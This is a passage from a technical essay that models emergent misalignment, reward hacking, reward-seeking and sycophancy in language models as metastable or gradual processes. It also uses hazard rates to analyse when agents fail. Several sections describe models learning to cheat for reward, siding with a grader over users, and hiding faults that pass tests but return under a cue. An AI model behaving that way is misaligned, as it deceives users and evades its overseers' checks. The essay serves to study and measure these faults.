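There is also no agreed order parameter. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. A jump in the overall rate might therefore come from one behaviour while the others barely change.

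### How smooth growth can look like a flip

Let p be the share of a model's answers that show some trait. The trait's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are zero when p is one half and strongly negative when the trait is rare. Suppose the trait starts in one answer in a million and every training step raises its log-odds by 0.01. The log-odds start at −13.8, so they reach zero after about 1,380 steps.

| Training step | Share of answers with the trait |
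|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.015% |
| 920 | 1% |
| 1,160 | 10% |
| 1,380 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 90% |

The trait stays below 1% for two thirds of the time it takes to reach 50%, and then goes from 10% to 90% in 440 steps, even though there is no barrier and nothing special happens at any one step. Rao and colleagues tested their model with 400 answers at a time. A test of that size at step 500 would have a 94% chance of finding no example of the trait.

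Growth of this kind would also explain why misalignment appears late. In the cases where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it became detectable. A barrier that gives way after the task is learned could produce this delay, but so could the coding habit and misalignment growing together from the first step. A habit that starts in 10% of answers has log-odds of −2.2, and a trait that starts in one in a million has log-odds of −13.8. If both gain log-odds at the same rate, the habit reaches 50% in about a sixth of the time the trait needs.

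The scoring rule can sharpen the change further. If alignment scores have a standard deviation of 5 and their average falls by one point a step, the share of answers below the cut-off of 30 rises from about 2% to 98% as the average falls from 40 to 20, but a developer who plotted only the average would see a steady decline.

Growth in log-odds has a theoretical basis in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the average level T of any trait then changes according to the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

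ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here s is an answer's score for the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The second term covers changes in how answers are scored, and is zero for traits that can be identified from the answer alone. If an answer either has the trait or lacks it, the covariance is p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where w₁ and w₀ are the average values of ω for answers with and without the trait. The log-odds then rise by ln(w₁/w₀) at each step. If that ratio stays constant, this gives the curve in the table.

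A trait can spread during fine-tuning even if the grader does not reward it directly. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the model came to follow almost every wrong hint in a separate test. With four options, copying a hint that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing, so training reinforced hint-following. In a simpler simulation, a trait that no answer showed at the start never appeared, however closely it would have correlated with the reward.

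The equation closely matched the measured change over 100 updates, but it is an identity, so it would hold for an abrupt change too. Calculating ω requires the model from after the update, so the equation explains where a change came from but does not predict that the next one will be smooth. That prediction requires something that keeps the trait's advantage steady.

The gain in log-odds need not be steady. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* include a model that can either do its task properly, which earns the reward 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earns it. If honest work is much more common at first, the model learns to do that and continues for a long time before turning sharply to cheating. The update for each action is proportional both to how often the model tries it and to how much reward it earns, so while cheating is rare, its log-odds rise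 at a rate proportional to how often the model cheats. If cheating starts out ten times rarer, the wait is about ten times longer, whereas with a steady gain of 0.01 per step it would be only 230 steps longer. The quiet period is longer and the turn sharper than in the table, but there is still no barrier.

Researchers have started to measure what sets these rates. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for separating the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical sketch posted online, reaches a similar conclusion. In its equations, the number of different tasks needed for reward-seeking to dominate rises as a power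 of its initial rarity. Crossing that threshold determines the outcome without any chance event, so it resembles a change in the drive more than a nucleation.

*Physics of RL* lists whether real training follows an S-shaped curve as an open question, and the measurements so far are too sparse to answer it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader, but four points from one run are too few to tell a steady rise from a jump. The trend also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect.

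### Telling growth from escape

As with grokking, repeated runs from one saved model would help to separate the two explanations. Here the runs would show how much the time the trait takes to pass a fixed level varies. Escape over a high barrier is memoryless, so the standard deviation of the waiting times is about as large as their average, whereas growth from the same starting point under the same drive takes nearly the same time in each run.

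Noise blurs this less than one might expect. If the log-odds have a distance L to climb and gain μ per step on average, with a random part of standard deviation σ, the relative scatter of the arrival times is

σ/√(Lμ).

In the example above, L is 13.8 and μ is 0.01. Even with σ at 0.05, five times the average gain, the scatter is only about 13%, compared with about 100% for escape over a high barrier.

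Small scatter in timing doesn't completely rule out a barrier, since Dong's circuits with low barriers also formed at regular times. Large scatter can arise without a barrier, because reinforcement learning acts on the answers the model happens to produce. Soubki and colleagues' model produced 128 answers per update. At that rate, a one-in-a-million trait appears about once in 7,800 updates. If training can strengthen the trait only after it has appeared, the wait for the first example is memoryless and so varies widely between runs. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point also settled on different actions with equal rewards, because the actions that happened to be sampled more often early on were reinforced and then sampled even more.

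The experiment should therefore also vary the batch size. If a trait is merely rare, doubling the number of answers per update halves the wait for the first answer that shows it. If the trait is behind a barrier, the wait should grow exponentially with batch size, because larger batches weaken the noise that has to carry the model across. Changing the drive gives another check, because when a trait's log-odds rise steadily, halving the rate only doubles the time it takes to reach a probability of one half.

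Schreiber and Goldstein ran two seeds per model, for about 40 steps each, which gives a first but very small sample of onset times. They mark onset at the last checkpoint where the model trained on insecure code was not significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. In the table, a larger shift means greater misalignment.

| Model | Shift in alignment score, first and second seed | Last safe step, first and second seed |
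|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 and 4.42 | 8 and 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 and 1.21 | 24 and 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 and 2.06 | none found and 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 and 2.29 | none found and 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 and 1.00 | none found and 32 |

The two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs agree and the two Qwen3-235B runs differ by a factor of two, which could happen under either explanation. In each of the last three rows, one run flipped and the other shifted in the harmful direction, but not far enough to be statistically significant. Misalignment in these models appeared near the end of training, so training may have ended before it could appear in the other runs. Gradual growth fits this pattern at least as well as chance escape over a barrier, though only a much larger number of runs could distinguish the two.

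Gradual growth would also make the problem easier to manage. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Intermediate versions of GPT-4o were not available, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost 98% of the performance on the task.

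### What "irreversible" can mean

A change is irreversible in the strictest sense if there is no way back to the old state. Changes to a model's weights rarely meet this definition, because a developer can save the weights before an update and reload them later. OpenAI in effect did this in 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. Changes made with an adapter are even easier to undo, since removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. An ice crystal can be melted, but there is no saved copy of the original liquid to restore. To recover a model from a backup, the developer must have kept the old version and must know when the fault began, because any backup made after that also contains the fault.

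Hysteresis is a weaker kind of irreversibility. Every fine-tuned model shows it in a trivial way, because its weights stay where they are when training stops, even if no barrier holds them there. A better test is whether reversing a change takes longer or stronger training than making it, as it did in Ersoy and Wiesner's network, which took thousands of epochs to recover a lost feature. In groups of agents, the members can keep one another from changing back, which is closer to the physical case.

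A model can also lose its ability to learn. Dong's small language model lost its ability to learn induction until Dong reset some of its weights. Rao and colleagues review evidence that networks trained on one thing after another gradually learn less from new examples, as some of their units permanently stop activating and their weights grow large. Such a model could be hard to correct even if no barrier separated it from better behaviour and its developers knew exactly what to teach it.

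Restoring a model's earlier weights does not undo the actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Training a model back

Emergent misalignment appears easy to reverse. OpenAI fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code on secure code, and its measured misalignment was 0% after 30 steps, or 120 examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment, and OpenAI says these can come from a field unrelated to the harmful ones. By comparison, Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 insecure examples to misalign their models. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but nothing in them suggests that misalignment is harder to reverse than to cause.

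Rao and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning one model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. In their first experiment, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Forty examples of good advice realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again, so the apparent hysteresis came largely from the data. The difference in length does not explain the original misalignment, which they reproduced, and their finding does not show that OpenAI's result has the same cause. But the speed of a reversal is weak evidence about a barrier unless the two sets of examples match in superficial features such as length.

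Some of the trait may also remain when its measured rate is 0%. If none of 400 answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. With the steady gain of 0.01 used earlier, a trait at 0.75% would need about 490 further steps of harmful training to reach one half, while a trait at one in a million would need 1,380. Two models that both score zero could therefore need very different amounts of harmful training to relapse.

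Some treatments hide the fault without removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite models that pass standard tests after such treatment but misbehave again when a prompt contains the right cue. Schreiber and Goldstein found that even early stopping protected some models better than others. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved no worse than the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved about as badly as the fully trained one.

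### When further training entrenches a fault

Further training does not always bring a model back towards good behaviour, even if the training contains nothing harmful. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by generating several answers, selecting one and fine-tuning on it. Developers like these methods because they require few or no human-written answers. Africa and Mani applied seven of them to 108 models, each of which they had deliberately given one of four faults.

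Consistency training usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The most effective methods did so in roughly three quarters or more of the runs. Sycophancy usually got worse, falling in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The training had little systematic effect on the remaining fault, a reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

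For methods that select the highest-scoring of k answers, Africa and Mani proved that a fault becomes more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. In the extreme case where faulty answers always score higher than sound ones, a fault present in a share p of answers will appear in 1 − (1 − p)^k of those selected. With k = 3, a fault in 20% of answers rises to 49% in the first round, and to 87% in the second if the model fully adopts the selected answers. But their experiments suggest that selection was not the main cause of the changes they observed. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers without selection produced much of the reduction in the less stable faults, while selection and revision helped sycophancy grow.

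Self-agreement could create a real barrier. Suppose a model learned whichever type of answer won a majority among three samples. A share p of faulty answers would then become 3p² − 2p³, so a share of 40% would fall to 35%, and a share of 60% would rise to 65%. One half would act like the critical radius of a bubble, with smaller faults dying out and larger ones taking over. None of the seven methods is a plain majority vote, so this is only an illustration of why the same training might remove a fault from one model and entrench it in another.

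"Entrench" in the paper's title means that the fault became more frequent after consistency training. Africa and Mani did not measure whether a model that had become more sycophantic then took more examples to correct, as hysteresis would require. It would be simple to test this by fine-tuning the models from before and after consistency training on the same corrective examples and counting how many each one needs.

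### What an update cannot reach

Rollback and realignment work only on copies that the developer controls. Once someone has published a model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the old version or fine-tune it further, even if the publisher deletes the original page. Li and colleagues have posted the misaligned models from their experiments online so that others can study them, and those models will remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The same applies to a model that its developer published in good faith and later found to be faulty.

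A faulty model's output can also remain in use after the model is replaced. If a company has merged insecure code from the model into its products, restoring earlier weights will not remove the vulnerabilities. Engineers have to find and repair each flawed change, which is possible only if they kept a record of what the model wrote. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite evidence that misalignment can pass to a second model trained on the first one's output, in which case restoring the first model would not fix the second.

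## How long a single AI run lasts before it fails

An agent with fixed weights can still fail in the middle of a run. If a run behaves like a supercooled liquid, nucleation theory predicts that its risk of failing in the next hour is the same after a hundred hours as after one. The risk of failure per unit of time, among runs that have not yet failed, is called the hazard rate.

### What a constant hazard implies

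Let S(t) be the share of runs that have not failed by time t, and h the hazard rate. In a short interval dt, a share h dt of the survivors fails, so dS/dt = −hS and

S(t) = exp(−ht).

Half the runs have failed when ht = ln 2, so the half-life is about 0.69/h. The chance that a run of age a lasts a further time t is S(a + t)/S(a), which is again exp(−ht), so it doesn't depend on the run's age. At a hazard of 1% an hour, the half-life is about 69 hours, and a run that has already lasted 69 hours has an even chance of lasting another 69.

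The hazard is constant only if the system forgets its past much faster than it escapes. Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability*, describe escape as a long series of failed attempts. A disturbance pushes the system towards the exit, the system falls back, and the next attempt starts afresh. Eventually one attempt happens to go all the way. They also quote a limit on the error for systems that have detailed balance and start in equilibrium. If R is the time the system takes to forget its starting point and E is the average escape time, the true survival curve differs from an exponential by at most

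(R/E)/(1 + R/E).

If forgetting is a hundred times faster than escape, the difference is at most one percentage point. If it is only twice as fast, the difference could be as large as 33 points.

Fernandez and colleagues' own theorems apply without detailed balance, which learned systems often lack, but they require the system to keep returning to one particular configuration. An agent never returns exactly, because its context grows with every action. The prediction can apply to an agent only if old messages stop affecting its behavior, so that correcting a small mistake effectively returns it to its earlier state.

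Most of the evidence on agents concerns task failure, which is only a proxy for a sudden, lasting change in behaviour. An agent can fail to find a bug without such a change, and it may still finish its task after its behaviour has changed for the worse. But researchers have scored tens of thousands of runs for success or failure, which is enough data to study when failures occur.

### A half-life for agents

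METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates an agent by its time horizon. This is how long a human needs to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues at METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found that the horizon of the best agents had been doubling every seven months.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The agent's half-life is then its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The horizon for a success rate p, as a fraction of the 50% horizon, is ln p/ln 0.5, which is about a third (0.32) for 80% reliability and a seventieth for 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR had estimated horizons of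 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. He judged that the exponential curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, which has one more adjustable number, but did not compare them formally.

Even a perfect exponential fit would not be evidence of a barrier. Ord explains the curve by treating a long task as a series of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task. If each subtask carries the same independent risk, the survival curve is exponential even though the agent has no metastable state to escape from. The time axis also measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent runs, and each point on the curve comes from different tasks. The data show whether an agent completed a two-hour task, but not when a failed run went wrong.

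Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. But the human curve also pooled people of different ability, which can by itself make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

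### The case for a falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard, a smaller one a hazard that falls as the task goes on, and a larger one a hazard that rises. Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The following month Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this analysis and gave up the constant hazard. What persuaded Ord was that the shape was significantly below 1 for every model.

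The shape matters most far from the 50% horizon. The table compares three workers who all succeed half the time on one-hour tasks.

| Shape κ | Success on four-hour tasks | Longest task with 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 | 31% | 0.04 seconds |

With the shape value for humans, the Weibull curve predicts a success rate of about 22% at eight times the half-life, which agrees with the human results at 12 hours. But it also implies that people can be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a twenty-fifth of a second, which is not credible. Ord notes that the log-logistic curve, the type METR uses, fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. He calls the horizons at high reliability "deeply uncertain" because the data are not enough to determine which curve is right.

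### How a mixture imitates a falling hazard

The fitted shape describes a curve for many tasks combined, and the hazard for that curve can fall over time even if it doesn't fall for any single task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a constant 50% chance of surviving each hour of a hard one.

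| Task length | Success, easy kind | Success, hard kind | Average success | Apparent risk in the final hour | Two runs of one task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% | 53% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% | 22% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% | 9% |

The apparent risk is calculated by comparing the average success rate with that of tasks one hour shorter. This risk falls from 30% to 11% because hard tasks fail early, leaving a growing share of easy ones, not because the agent becomes more reliable the longer it works. By four hours, hard tasks make up only 9% of the successes.

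Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) made it precise in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the curve across tasks is a Weibull with shape κ, the hazard within each task can have any shape k ≥ κ, provided that the tasks differ in difficulty by the right amount. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within every task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the usual fit gave a shape of 0.53. Hamilton's estimates set a lower limit on the shape within a task but don't show how the hazard changes during it.

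### What repeated runs can separate

The last column of the table gives the missing information, which is how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the hazard really fell, two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed in 49% of cases, the square of 70%. In the mixture the figure is 53%, because success on the first run suggests that the task is easy. At four hours the gap is wider, with 22% in the mixture and 13% if the tasks were equally hard.

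The column also repeats the average success rates, one row early. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does, because with a constant hazard two hours of exposure carry the same risk whether they come in one piece or two. Zhao extended this to hazards that change. Give each task a difficulty Z, so that a run succeeds with probability

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k).

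The probability that two independent runs both succeed is the square of the probability that one does, so the exponent doubles. Making a single run 2^(1/k) times as long has the same effect, whatever the value of Z. The curve for two successes is therefore the curve for one success with its time axis compressed by that factor. The factor is 2 for a constant hazard (k = 1), 3.2 for k = 0.6 and 1.4 for k = 2, so k can be calculated from the measured factor.

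Experimenters who study freezing have run into the same confusion. In *Long-term deep supercooling of large-volume water via surface sealing with immiscible liquids* (2018), the exponential law implied that 0.22% of the water samples would still be liquid after ten days and practically none after a hundred. Yet no sample froze between day 3 and day 100. Differences between the samples could explain this. According to *A statistical theory of nucleation in the presence of uncharacterised impurities*, a particle only a nanometre across can greatly lower the barrier, so samples that look identical may freeze at very different rates. In *Heterogeneous nucleation of supercooled water, and the effect of an added catalyst* (2002), Heneghan, Wilson and Haymet avoided the problem by repeatedly cooling, freezing and thawing a single sample. Its freezing times were consistent with a constant rate.

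### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public sets of results, which cover 170 and 228 tasks and together contain more than 60,000 runs. No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1, as it would if the hazard clearly fell within tasks. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence that the hazard does not fall.

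For the strongest models, the estimates instead suggested that the hazard rises during a run. In the older set, Zhao compared runs launched in different batches for five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates of k were between about 2.3 and 4.1, and all five intervals excluded a constant or falling hazard. In the newer set, only five of the ten leading models had enough runs for this comparison, and three of those five intervals excluded a constant or falling hazard. When Zhao used every pair of runs but kept only tasks whose human completion times METR had measured rather than estimated, none of the ten intervals excluded it.

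These results depend on several assumptions that cannot be tested with these data. Repeated runs of the same task must be independent. If two runs share a faulty server, or the model makes nearly the same choices each time, their outcomes match too often and the estimate of k is too high. Comparing runs from different batches removes only the causes shared within a batch. The spread of difficulty must also be the same for short and long tasks, and the curve across tasks must be log-logistic. Errors in the recorded human times may instead make the estimate of k too low and hide a rising hazard.

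Using k to describe what happens during a run also assumes that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. METR never observed one task at several lengths. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, k can exceed 1 even though the hazard stays constant throughout each run. Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly up to different points, which would distinguish this case from one where the hazard rises during the run.

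For the nucleation model, how often repeated runs agree may matter more than the value of k. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when METR ran a model several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If chance escapes caused most failures, the same agent should have mixed results on many more tasks. The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether the agent can do the task at all.

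### Agents watched at every step

Measuring a hazard directly requires recording when each run fails. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, did this with a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. The researchers ran eight models 84,540 times, varying the character the agent played, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

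This resembles a flip in behaviour more than failing a programming task does, because the agent abandons a course it could easily have continued. On average, 17.6% of runs ended early. 6.2% ended at the first step and the other 11.4% over the next 19 steps, a hazard of about 0.7% per step, or a ninth of the risk at the first step.

The steep start could again come from mixing runs with different constant hazards. Agents told to play a child had nearly nine times the odds of giving in at any step as agents playing an adult, so the runs most likely to give in would end first even if each run's hazard were constant. The pattern also differed between models. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, although GPT-4o-mini gave in so rarely that its curve depends on very few events. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mainly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral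 Small had a second period of high risk late in the run. Mixing constant hazards cannot explain this late rise, because it can only make the overall hazard fall, so the risk itself must have changed with time in at least some runs.

The agents could see the current step number, whereas molecules in a supercooled liquid have no clock. A model can learn from human writing that people tire of waiting, and then act impatient at step 17. Taking the reward also ended the run, so the experiment could not show whether an agent that took it would have stayed impatient or become patient again.

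The risk of failure in a conversation also depends on what has happened so far. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) reports that abrupt changes of subject sharply raised the hazard of an inconsistent answer, while conversations that moved gradually between subjects tended to last. A sudden change of subject is an outside disturbance, so the failures it causes are weak evidence of how long an undisturbed conversation would last.

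### Mistakes, recovery and a hazard that settles

Errors within a run also tend to follow one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects several measurements of this pattern. In one benchmark, after a tool call that departed from the usual route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks produce more errors at every stage, so difficulty may explain part of this pattern.

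The same study models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In its example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. A contaminated run can also recover. The hazard, which is the chance that a run still going will fail at the next step, climbs towards 3% if recovery is impossible. It settles at about 0.55% if a contaminated run has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, and at about 0.26% if that chance is 50%.

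Fernandez and colleagues describe this mechanism, with recovery as the return to the starting state. The first steps are relatively safe because an error has to occur before it can cause a failure. After that, if recovery is much faster than failure, the effect of any particular mistake soon fades and the hazard is nearly constant. It is approximately the rate of new errors multiplied by the chance that an error becomes fatal before the agent corrects it. Better recovery can therefore make a run last several times longer even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

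A model of this kind could also describe a lasting change in behaviour, if researchers could identify the contaminated state. The study notes one possible example from Vending-Bench, where agents manage a simulated vending business over a long period. Every model had some runs that broke down, and the breakdowns did not coincide with the context filling up. This rules out a full context as the explanation for when runs fail, but it does not establish that the hazard is constant.

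### Failure when a task grows too large

Some researchers attribute failure to a limit that the agent reaches rather than to bad luck. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, gave agents puzzles that involved moving objects between rooms and containers. They varied how many things the agents had to track and how much each step depended on earlier ones. A simulator recorded the true position of everything, so they could compare the agent's own record with the true positions at each step.

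Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every puzzle of size 5, did worse at size 10 and solved none at size 20 or more. A finer scan put the sharp drop at a size of about 14, compared with about 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. Song and Cai argue that this drop points to a limit on how much an agent can track, because a gradual build-up of errors would produce a smooth decline. They found similar patterns in a navigation task and a tool-use task, with different limits.

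Random failures can produce a cliff like this. The puzzles allowed up to 40 steps. If a larger puzzle raised the chance of failure at each step from 0.1% to 10%, the success rate over 40 steps would drop from 96% to under 2%, even though each failure was still random. Nucleation produces equally steep changes when the drive increases, as in the Trento superfluid. The cliff is also sharp partly because of how Song and Cai selected the puzzle. In pilot runs, it was the only candidate to meet their criteria for the main tests, one of which was a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring settings.

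Repeated runs of the same puzzle would again help show whether failures come from a strict limit or from chance. Near a strict limit, a given puzzle's runs should all succeed or all fail, whereas chance should produce a mix. The experiment does not distinguish the two, because each of the 100 runs at a given setting used a different puzzle and the model ran at a temperature of zero.

In 71% to 78% of failed runs near the cliff, the agent's record of the world became mostly wrong before its first impossible action, typically two steps earlier. In the main puzzle, the average accuracy of Haiku's record was 84% three steps before that action, then 68%, 51% and finally 39%. The average would fall in much the same way whether each record degraded gradually or collapsed suddenly at a slightly different moment. In either case, the visible failure comes later than the change that caused it. *Dependable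 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* likewise cites 1,794 runs of coding agents in which the errors tended to begin early and their symptoms appeared late. Survival times based on visible failures therefore overstate how long an agent ran before going wrong.

### A countdown in the text itself

The prompt could also determine in advance when a response turns bad. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives a formula for this moment from a single attention head with no randomness. In the formula, the vector P stands for the prompt, G for good output and B for bad output. The dot product of two vectors, written P·G for P and G, is larger when they are long and point in similar directions.

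Suppose the head has produced n good tokens. It forms a weighted average of everything so far, giving the prompt a weight proportional to exp(P·G) and each good token a weight proportional to exp(G·G). It then produces whichever of G and B has the larger dot product with that average. The two are level when

exp(P·G) × P·(G − B) = n × exp(G·G) × G·(B − G).

On the left is the prompt's pull towards good output. On the right is a pull towards bad output that grows with every good token. This can happen if G·B is larger than G·G, so that good output leads more strongly to bad output than to more of itself. Solving for n gives the tipping point

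n* = exp(P·G − G·G) × P·(G − B)/[G·(B − G)].

For example, let G·G = 1, G·B = 1.1, P·G = 1 and P·B = 0.5. Then n* = 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the output turns bad after about five good tokens. If a different prompt raises P·G to 2 and the other values stay the same, n* rises to about 41.

The good output that Johnson and Huo call a "metastable attractor" is not metastable in the physical sense, because no barrier holds it in place and its end doesn't depend on a fluctuation. Each good token brings the change closer, as with the slowly merging clusters in self-attention. The hazard is zero until the tipping point, when failure becomes certain. An observer can therefore learn a great deal about the risk of failure from how long the response has run, and repeated runs would all fail at the same token.

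Real models have many heads and layers. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) tested a revised formula on six small models with 124 million to 410 million weights. Leaving aside two borderline cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the output would turn bad at once or later in 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt. But always predicting an immediate turn would have been right in 13 of all 18 combinations, so the test provides little evidence about whether the formula can predict the number of tokens before a late turn. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) used a version for many layers, which classified 19 of 21 cases correctly, including some from a model with 12 billion weights. All of these models are old and far weaker than current ones. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could move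 the vectors far enough apart to make good output permanently stable, at least for particular subjects.

Chance plays a limited role in this account. When the prompt favours good and bad output almost equally, random sampling can determine which appears. Hunter (2025), in *The physics of AI hallucination*, quotes Johnson's view that "the only random bit is the last step", the choice of the next token. But that token joins the context and affects every later calculation, so one unlikely choice can make two otherwise identical runs diverge. The formula describes how a response would develop without such unlikely choices. It may therefore explain only a small part of what happens in a long agent run, where replies from tools and people also vary.

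### Do long runs have metastable beliefs?

The most direct claim that agents behave like metastable systems comes from *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027), posted in September 2026 ahead of a conference the following year. Song and Cai reconstructed the task state implied by an agent's actions and messages, and compared it with the true state over time. The abstract lists "metastable belief dynamics" among the findings, meaning that an agent kept a correct or incorrect picture of the world for some time before switching.

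The main test of this used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Agents left incorrect states quickly, but they often left successful ones too. Song and Cai conclude in an appendix that the states are "shallow and recoverable", and in their summary of the evidence they list the result as an alternative explanation rather than as support. A state that an agent leaves this easily has little or no barrier around it, so for this task, at least, the measurements count against the claim in the abstract.

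In a simulated customer-service task, errors clustered in time, with long streaks more common than they would be if each step failed independently. A model in which the agent switches between two states, with a fixed chance of switching at each step, explained more of this pattern. The time spent in each state would then be memoryless, as nucleation requires, but this wouldn't be evidence of a barrier, because the time spent in a state with no barrier would also be memoryless. Signs of strain early in a run only slightly predicted a later error. Ranking runs by these signs placed a run that would fail above one that would succeed 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well.

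Song and Cai also did not vary the noise, which is necessary to test for a barrier. They ran all their experiments at a temperature of zero with a fixed random seed.

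## What a long quiet record and warning signs can show

Researchers who study agent runs usually have many failures to analyse, but the operator of a deployed system more often has a long record in which the feared change has never happened. Such a record puts an upper bound on the rate of flips, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

Suppose every conversation carries the same small chance p of a flip, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n conversations without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to exp(−pn). When p = 3/n this is exp(−3), or about 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one flip in more than 95% of records of that length. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore below about

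3/n.

After a billion conversations without a flip, the flip rate could still be as high as three per billion at 95% confidence, or 4.6 per billion at 99%. At three per billion, the next ten billion conversations would produce about 30 flips on average.

The probability of those flips depends on what one believed about the rate beforehand. If every rate seemed equally plausible, the chance of at least one flip in the next m conversations is m/(n + m), which is 91% for the next ten billion and 9% for the next hundred million. Someone with good reason to expect a much lower rate would give much lower figures, and the record alone is not enough to determine who is right.

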